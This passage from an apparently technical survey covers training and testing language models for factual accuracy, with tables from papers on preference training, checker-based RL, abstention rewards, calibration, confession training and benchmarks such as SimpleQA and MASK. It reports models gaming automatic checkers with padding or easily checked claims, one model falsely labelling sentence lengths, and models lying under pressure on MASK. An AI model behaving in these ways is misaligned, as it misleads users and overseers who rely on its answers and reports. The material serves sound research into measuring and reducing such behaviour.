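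Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without a reference source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. The question's wording affected the score, since "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get both "cello" and "basketball", which would make the model look unsure of the instrument. A more serious problem is that a consistent mistake, such as the 27% for dark matter, would get the highest score.

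The table gives average claims per answer for 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set.

| Training | Correct (biographies) | Wrong (biographies) | Correct (medicine) | Wrong (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 1, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 1, pairs scored by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
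| Llama 2, SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2, pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With Wikipedia as the reference, errors in biographies fell by more than half and correct claims rose at least slightly. Since FActScore supplied both the training signal and the test, the model might only have learned to score well on FActScore. To check, Tian and colleagues paid people to count errors against the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. For medical answers, accuracy rose by 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore, so part of the FActScore gain probably came from fitting the metric.

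The trained models also wrote in a more direct, objective style, and GPT-4 judged their answers less conversational than before in 78% of comparisons for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. The claim count is a better reason to trust these answers than the new tone, though a reader could easily rely on the tone instead.

A preferred biography can still contain errors, and the loss raises the probability of those errors along with the rest of the text. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected answer. The problem is worse in ordinary preference datasets, because raters sometimes prefer the less factual answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses a binary factuality label to correct such pairs.

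### Checking answers while the model trains

Preference pairs usually come from the model as it was before training. Its mistakes change as it learns, so the old pairs no longer match them. In RL, the model instead writes several new answers to a question at each step. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

This needs a fast checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time to check a long answer against Google search results from about two minutes to under five seconds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, on questions that another model had invented. If an answer has *T* claims and the search results support *F* of them, its reward is

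$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{judged better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. The third, which is 1 or 0 before weighting, rewards relevance and general quality. Of the two biographies of the bridge's engineer discussed earlier, one has seven of its ten claims supported, and the other has only four claims, all supported. The first term gives them 0.64 and 0.80, so the shorter biography scores higher. At λ = 0.1, the detail term adds 0.21 and 0.16, which doesn't reverse the order. The extra 1 in the first term's denominator still discourages extreme brevity, since a single correct claim earns only 0.5.

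| Llama 3.1 8B, average of six test sets | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judged better than the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| RL, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| RL, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| RL, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

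Rewarding accuracy and detail gave the best claim counts but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, an answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer about having few details, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the reward largely stopped this padding. The model's answers then contained about five more supported claims each than the original model's, and half as many unsupported ones. It had no search tool, so the original model must already have contained knowledge that its answers left out.

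Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check these results, because they considered it too expensive. They used different models for the training reward and the final test, but the same procedure for both.

### The same checker with imitation and with reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, made the most important comparison here by using the same claim-level checker, VeriScore, for both SFT and RL. VeriScore picked the most accurate of eight answers by Qwen3 8B as a target for SFT, and it scored new answers during RL. They also tried their own reward, which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

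| Qwen3 8B | Wrong claims (biographies) | Wrong claims (WildHalu) | Answers preferred on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| SFT on its most accurate answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| RL, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| RL, all or nothing | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9% |

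Training the model to imitate the answers that the checker rated highest removed about 1% of wrong claims, while using the same checker to reward answers removed about 20%. One likely reason is that the best of eight poor biographies still contains many errors, and SFT trains the model to repeat them. Expert-verified text would avoid this problem but introduce facts that the model doesn't know. Imitation also worked better in the Meta experiment, which combined it with training in how to reason.

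Rewarding general quality made the model less accurate. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in a sample answer, the quality judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The all-or-nothing reward strongly discourages doubtful claims. If each claim in an answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims will have no errors 36% of the time, and one with 10 claims 60% of the time. After training, the average biography had 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.6 instead of 8.8). On PopQA, a set of short questions about obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, and its right answers from about 20% to 18%. When it was told to answer every question, it got as many right as before, so it had lost no knowledge.

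One weakness is that an invented claim passes if the web pages don't mention the subject. For example, a model can make up a medal for the engineer if no page discusses the engineer's medals. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training prompts with fewer than three web pages, which reduces the problem but also removes the obscure subjects on which models invent most.

A correct final answer can rest on unsupported reasoning, so other rewards also cover how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for each reasoning step that the evidence supports, and *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards claims that agree with documents supplied to the model.

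### Giving "I don't know" a value

With short questions, a developer can set the penalty for a wrong answer directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a right answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is above 50%. If "I don't know" also got −1, guessing would never score worse than saying "I don't know".

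This works because training compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If a model answers a question four times, with three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average score is −0.75 and training favours "I don't know". If it gives two right answers, one wrong one and one "I don't know", the average is +0.25 and training discourages "I don't know". The model learns to decline questions when its other attempts fail, without anyone listing in advance what it knows.

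Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from one dataset, CRAG. The first two columns of the table below show average results on CRAG and three other datasets when the model answered from memory. In the last two columns, the model could read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right (from memory) | Wrong (from memory) | Right (CRAG, with documents) | Wrong (CRAG, with documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
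| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 48.4% | 33.1% |
| RL, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| RL, *TruthRL*'s reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 56.6% | 19.4% |

SFT on correct answers made the model less accurate and much less truthful when it had to rely on memory, as Gekhman and colleagues would have predicted. With the three-valued reward, the model gave nearly as many right answers as before training and well under half as many wrong ones. On school maths, which was absent from training, the reward lowered wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised accuracy. The model that had learned to say "I don't know" through SFT declined 91% of the maths problems. This is some evidence that models apply declining to new subjects better when they learn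 it through reward than through imitation.

Developers can choose how cautious the model should be by setting the reward for "I don't know." By the same arithmetic, a reward of −0.5 for declining should make the model answer whenever its chance of being right is above 25%, while a reward of +0.5 should make it answer only when that chance is above 75%. In the experiment, raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 increased refusals from 15% to 34% of questions and cut wrong answers from 27% to 16%.

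### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of declining, a model can answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for this called RLCR. If *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score. To see which confidence is best, let *p* be the real chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

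$$E[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form is highest when *q* equals *p*, because any other value subtracts something. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
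| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

An accurately stated confidence earns *p*² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Small changes to the reward can remove this second incentive. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability creates the same problem, even with the correctness reward included. An honest answer at 60% would then earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0.

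*TruthRL* chooses one threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that RLCR is equivalent to grading the model at every possible threshold and adding up the results.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require several documents to answer, with some of the documents missing. They then tested it on six other tasks, including trivia, science and maths.

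| Training | Accuracy (training task) | ECE (training task) | Accuracy (six other tasks) | ECE (six other tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration on the training task became nearly perfect, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved on the other tasks, where ordinary RL made it worse, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21. When the model answered such questions several times, its confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%. The reward mattered more than the request to reflect, since asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. In a version trained on maths, a short round of SFT before RLCR further improved calibration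 but reduced accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The proof identifies the best confidence to state but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a lightly tuned attempt with Qwen3 14B in which average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. A likely explanation, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that RL can learn only from confidence values the model states during training, so a model that never says "60%" can't be rewarded for saying it. Imitation is useful here because examples can show the model a range of values before the rewards begin.

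### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

The rewards discussed so far depend on whether claims are right. A model can also be dishonest about what it did, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training to address this. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a second output that listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed them, and noted any uncertainty. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty. The confession did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

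In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed instructions. If the model misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of the times it misbehaved.

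OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The main answers got worse while the judge's scores for them rose. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. The proposed reason is that a true account is easier to support with evidence than an invented one. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

When the model failed to confess, it was usually because it was confused, so the method can do little about factual mistakes that the model doesn't recognise. Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault also leads it to admit others. According to *Split Personality Training*, another team trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that they also admitted hidden objectives.

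### How models exploit automatic checkers

A model can learn to exploit any gap between the checker's score and the truth. The simplest way is to write short answers, which contain fewer mistakes. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing reward led to brief, uninformative answers unless a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The extreme case is refusing to answer anything. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI checker with a simple rule-based one, the model gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time but, judging by the scores, got almost none right. A crude rule presumably rejects many correct answers for their wording, which makes declining to answer the safest choice.

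Rewarding the number of supported claims has the opposite effect. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-ran several published methods and found that, for every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. One reward rose with the number of such claims because its relevance term was too weak to matter. Another reward had a term that looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which was useless for ordinary questions. Models can also learn to make claims that are easy to check. With the VeriScore reward, Qwen3 drifted towards trivially true general statements, such as "The bridge was an important project for the area", that would pass almost any check.

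*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) limits padding by subtracting a fixed penalty ε for each claim. A supported claim scores 1 − ε and an unsupported one scores −ε, so a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above ε. But this penalty doesn't distinguish useful claims from useless ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) notes that claim checks score only the claims a model makes, and adds a list of what a full answer to each question should contain. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist, drawn from facts that the base model is known to have, so that training doesn't push the model to supply details it never learned.

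Errors in the checker's own judgement are harder to fix. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where the reasons a model gives for a decision can be scored exactly. After 150 steps of training against a deliberately weakened checker, the model had started to cite more reasons. Its score from the checker was 0.94, so a developer who saw only that number would have thought training was going well, but its exact score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67.

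A checker's random mistakes do less harm than its repeated ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that models exploited an error more when more training prompts shared it, although the learning rate affected whether exploitation grew or shrank. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect, so the exploit must have spread through the shared weights. An authoritative style would work on every prompt. If a checker is slightly too lenient towards text with exact figures, for example, the model can use them in answers about bridges, birds and medicines. When Chen, Asai and colleagues asked their checker for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, the model learned to write in the styles the checker favoured.

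A stronger checker helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges on medical and scientific answers 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. The model trained with the weaker checker stopped improving partway through, while the one trained with the stronger checker kept improving. Even so, of the points the stronger checker newly credited, the panel rejected 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

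Some claims can't be checked, and rewarding them anyway encourages bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) rewarded a model for declaring that a statement could be derived, whether or not it could. Models that were better at producing checkable evidence bluffed less, presumably because they could more often succeed honestly. For factual text, this suggests rewarding a claim only after the checker has found evidence for it, even though some true claims about obscure subjects will then go unrewarded.

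### What experts contribute to the reward

An expert who corrects a checking rule affects every answer the checker scores, while an expert who writes one training answer affects only what the model learns from that answer. Experts can, for example, correct the list of what a full answer should contain. A pharmacist can add that an answer about a blood thinner must mention bleeding, an omission that counting supported claims would not catch.

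Experts also need to audit the checker's verdicts, though their own labels are an unreliable standard. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trained a model to write weather reports and had three meteorologists label the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. The meteorologists often disagreed, and the AI judge used as the reward agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Direct conflicts between "supported" and "refuted" were rare, and the majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts' majority vote best.

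In *DeepFact*, experts working alone on claims from long research reports felt confident but were right on only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose substantially when they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons, and it rose more with better checkers. They adopted the checker's correct verdicts and rejected many of its wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to run the automatic checker first, then have experts review its low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the rest to catch high-confidence errors.

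The claim that Edwin Harle designed the Marrowby bridge could be such an error. An automatic checker would probably count the guidebook and the two websites as three sources, and a model trained on its verdict would learn to repeat the claim. The magazine's checker could give the automatic checker a rule to trace each source to its origin and count copies once.

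## Testing whether a model became more truthful or only sounds it

If an automatic checker wrongly accepts Edwin Harle as the bridge's designer, using it to reward a model in training can teach the model to repeat the claim. If the developer then tests the model with the same checker, the claim counts as correct. Even a test that judges every answer correctly can mislead, because the way it combines those judgements into a score may favour a model that guesses.

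### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, who proved that pre-training leads to hallucinations, also argue that hallucinations survive later training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions could rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

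*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in Nature in 2026, includes an experiment on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

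The same scoring would mislead a developer who had trained a model on expert-verified text. It would penalize a model that had learned from the experts when not to give an exact date, but not one that had learned only to give an exact date every time.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the scoring rule as part of the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

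$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that the Marrowby bridge opened in 1931:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Decline |

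(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2.) *TruthRL*'s reward is the case where *t* = 0.5. Stating the threshold lets one model, in principle, do well at every level of caution. If the threshold is hidden, models can't adjust to it, so a small penalty favors those that guess more and a large penalty favors those that abstain more.

The four frontier models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

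A model may also decline more often regardless of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after SFT, after preference training and at release. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the rate with that line and slightly lowered it without.

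Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that follows the rule and has stable beliefs won't decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one, but one version did so on 40% of the questions. The problem wasn't only that the models misjudged their own chances, because they still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it.

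Training on examples did not fully solve this. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on decisions that depended on the threshold, but the model evidently learned something narrower than the rule. It did not apply the rule consistently to thresholds missing from the training data, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt.

Larger models respond more to the minimum confidence set for answering, though not accurately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o declined more questions as this threshold rose. But when it was 80% confident, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%, where it should have answered. So if a model says "I don't know" more often after training on expert-verified text, the developer still needs to check whether it declines the right questions.

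### Asking the same question twice

One way to find out is to ask each question normally, then again with an instruction never to decline. The Nature paper includes such a comparison for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told never to decline | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
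| GPT-5-mini, told never to decline | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models have to answer, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini. On the plain questions, o4-mini looks better informed only because GPT-5-mini declined to answer some of them.

The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong. The instruction produced about 62 extra answers per hundred questions, and only about 6 of them (roughly 9%) were right, against 43% of the answers the model gave by choice (assuming the instruction didn't change those much). If the model had declined at random, the two rates would have been about the same. A developer could run this test on a model before and after fine-tuning on expert text. If the model has learned only to use the phrase "I don't know", the gap between the two rates should be small.

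### SimpleQA and its successors

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have a single short answer. The paper explains that long answers are much harder to score, and leaves open whether models that improve on short answers also improve on long ones.

The original set had flaws. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions, partly by removing duplicates and questions whose sources conflicted. Their headline score is the F1 score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions a model attempted:

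$$F_1 = \frac{2AC}{A+C}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{all}}, \qquad C = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{attempted}}$$

The last two columns of this table apply the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues to the published results, in points per hundred questions.

| Model (2025) | Right | Wrong | F1 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
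| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 52.3 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 23.4 | −50.5 | −197.5 |

GPT-4o gave almost four times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4 but had the higher F1 score. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer reverses their order, and a penalty of 3 puts Claude Opus 4 first overall. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, so these columns show only how much the ranking depends on the scoring.

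The grading rules keep some effects of style out of the score. The grader judges only the part of the reply that answers the question, and ignores extra detail that doesn't contradict the reference answer. It also ignores hedging if the reply settles on one answer. But expert text is likely to change both the extra detail and the hedging, so the test can miss some changes in truthfulness. A model that gives the right year for the bridge and then invents an architect gets full marks, as does one that gives the right year with unjustified certainty. A wrong answer is marked the same with or without "probably".

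Scores on the test have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI changed how it runs the test. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been declining to answer 82% of the questions while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. Epoch AI now tells models that wrong guesses are not penalised, and on average they decline less than 1% of the time. The test now better measures what a model knows, but it no longer measures whether the model avoids false statements.

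Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so each wrong answer cancels out a right one. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. The published figures imply that Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, while Carbon got about 5% wrong and 59% right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test a year earlier, frontier models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so models have improved more than the scores suggest.

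Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. This works out to about 69% for Fable and is 11% for Carbon. The name is easy to misread, because a model that answered 98% of all questions correctly and 2% wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Longer answers need claim-level tests. Min and colleagues advised reporting the numbers of claims and refusals with a FActScore. A developer comparing two models should also report a separate score for the prompts that both answered.

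### Separating lies from mistakes

All these tests compare answers with the facts, so they can't detect whether a model has contradicted what it represents as true. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues released in March 2025, compares a model's answers with each other. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

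1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false statement, for example in a press release.
2. In separate conversations, it answers three neutral questions about the same fact. For yes-or-no propositions there are also two indirect questions.
3. A second model works out what each answer implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

If the model's neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. An answer under pressure that contradicts that belief counts as a lie, and a factually wrong neutral answer counts as inaccuracy.

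Among ten well-known models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the test, which include asking the model to supply a false statistic, defend a falsehood it has already told, and continue a draft that contains one. A writing assistant in a newsroom could face a situation similar to the last.

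The test doesn't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model that picks up a cautious, noncommittal tone from expert text can lower its lie rate without telling the truth more often. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The test also covers only false statements, so it doesn't penalize leaving out an important fact. The automatic procedure agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples, so a change of a few points after fine-tuning would be weak evidence on its own.

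### Journalists as examiners

The largest test by journalists covered four finished products, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged the assistants' answers to news questions on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

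The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributed mainly to poor sourcing. An earlier BBC study found more errors, but the EBU and BBC warn that the results are not directly comparable.

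These rates can't isolate the effect of training text, because the assistants differed in their models, search tools and instructions, and an outdated answer may come from a bad search. But the results suggest that a test of accuracy alone would have missed many of the problems that journalists considered serious. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists many of these faults, including invented links, crediting a story to the wrong outlet, and changing an answer to suit the wording of the question. It lists an over-confident tone as a separate fault, whereas crowd workers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues tended to reward that tone.

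The EBU and BBC don't seem to have repeated the study in 2026, but other journalists have run smaller tests. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes one by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot noticed the false premise. The chatbots did better than the search engines overall, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

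This result doesn't contradict the EBU's, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is a narrower task than writing a properly sourced news answer. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Citation is a separate weakness. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has also started a regular benchmark, and its first instalment, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, concerns chatbots' "confidence problem".

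### What automatic tests leave out

The magazine's paragraph about the Marrowby bridge shows why newsroom criteria are hard to replace with a count of supported claims.

First, claim-level tests usually check only whether any evidence supports a claim, while newsrooms also check where that evidence came from.

A fact-checker can also miss a dropped attribution. The magazine attributed the three deaths to a local newspaper. A model that writes "three workers died" without citing the newspaper makes a stronger claim, but a checker that finds the newspaper report will probably accept both versions.

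Tests also tend to mishandle opinion. If a model calls a bridge the finest in the county, an editor would ask whose opinion that is. A checker may instead skip the sentence as unverifiable, or mark it as supported because a tourist brochure agrees.

Most factual tests end after one answer, so they can't measure whether a model corrects its mistakes. A test could show the model the reader's document about the approach road and ask for a revised paragraph. A good revision would change the claim about the budget and keep the opening date. The test should also include irrelevant or wrong documents, since a model that accepts every objection hasn't learned to correct mistakes.

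Developers could turn each of these into a yes-or-no question for an automatic judge, such as "Does the answer say who reported the deaths?" Journalists would have to write the questions and check the judge's answers, and the judge could still rate confident prose too highly.

### Taking style out of the judgement

One precaution is to rewrite every answer in the same plain tone before anyone judges it. A second model can do this by turning each answer into a list of short sentences without introductions, technical vocabulary or confident phrases. The judge then sees "The bridge opened on 14 May 1931", whichever model gave the answer and however it was worded.

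When the second model rewrites an answer, it may silently correct a wrong date or remove a warranted hedge. To check for silent corrections, the developer can plant errors in some answers and count how many remain after rewriting. Because hedges may be lost, the developer should measure confidence on the original answers and use the rewritten ones only to judge the facts.

Another precaution is to measure how strongly style affects the judge. This requires four versions of each test answer, true and false, each in assertive and plain wording. In an invented example, the judge accepts these shares of them as correct:

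| | Plain wording | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 90% | 95% |
| False answers | 30% | 50% |

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true both before and after fine-tuning, but training changes its wording from plain to assertive. If the judge accepts 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones when the wording is plain, it accepts 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% of the answers before training. If those rates rise to 95% and 50% when the wording is assertive, it accepts 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% after training. The model's measured accuracy rises 11 points even though the share of true answers hasn't changed.

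With the four rates, the developer can correct for this. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the answers, and accepts true answers at a rate *h* and false ones at a rate *f* in the same style, then

$$\text{share of answers that are true} = \frac{a-f}{h-f}$$

After training, this gives (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is correct. The correction works only if the test answers resemble the model's own, and it becomes unreliable when *h* and *f* are close. That would happen with the quality judge that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested, whose scores barely changed when an error was corrected.

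### The missing experiment

A developer can use better tests to find out whether a model became more truthful, but not whether the fact-checking was the reason. That would require training copies of one base model on checked and unchecked versions of the same articles, with each version written in both an authoritative and a plain style. No published study seems to have done this. The closest is *Knowingly Wrong*, which applied the same style rules to right and wrong answers, but its wrong answers were deliberate falsehoods rather than the mistakes a fact-checker would find.

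One sentence from such an experiment might look like this, if the writer had misread a note and the checker corrected the year:

| | Authoritative | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | The Marrowby bridge was inaugurated on 14 May 1931, as the county council's minutes confirm. | The Marrowby bridge opened on 14 May 1931. The county council's minutes give that date. |
| Unchecked | The Marrowby bridge was inaugurated on 14 May 1913, as the county council's minutes confirm. | The Marrowby bridge opened on 14 May 1913. The county council's minutes give that date. |

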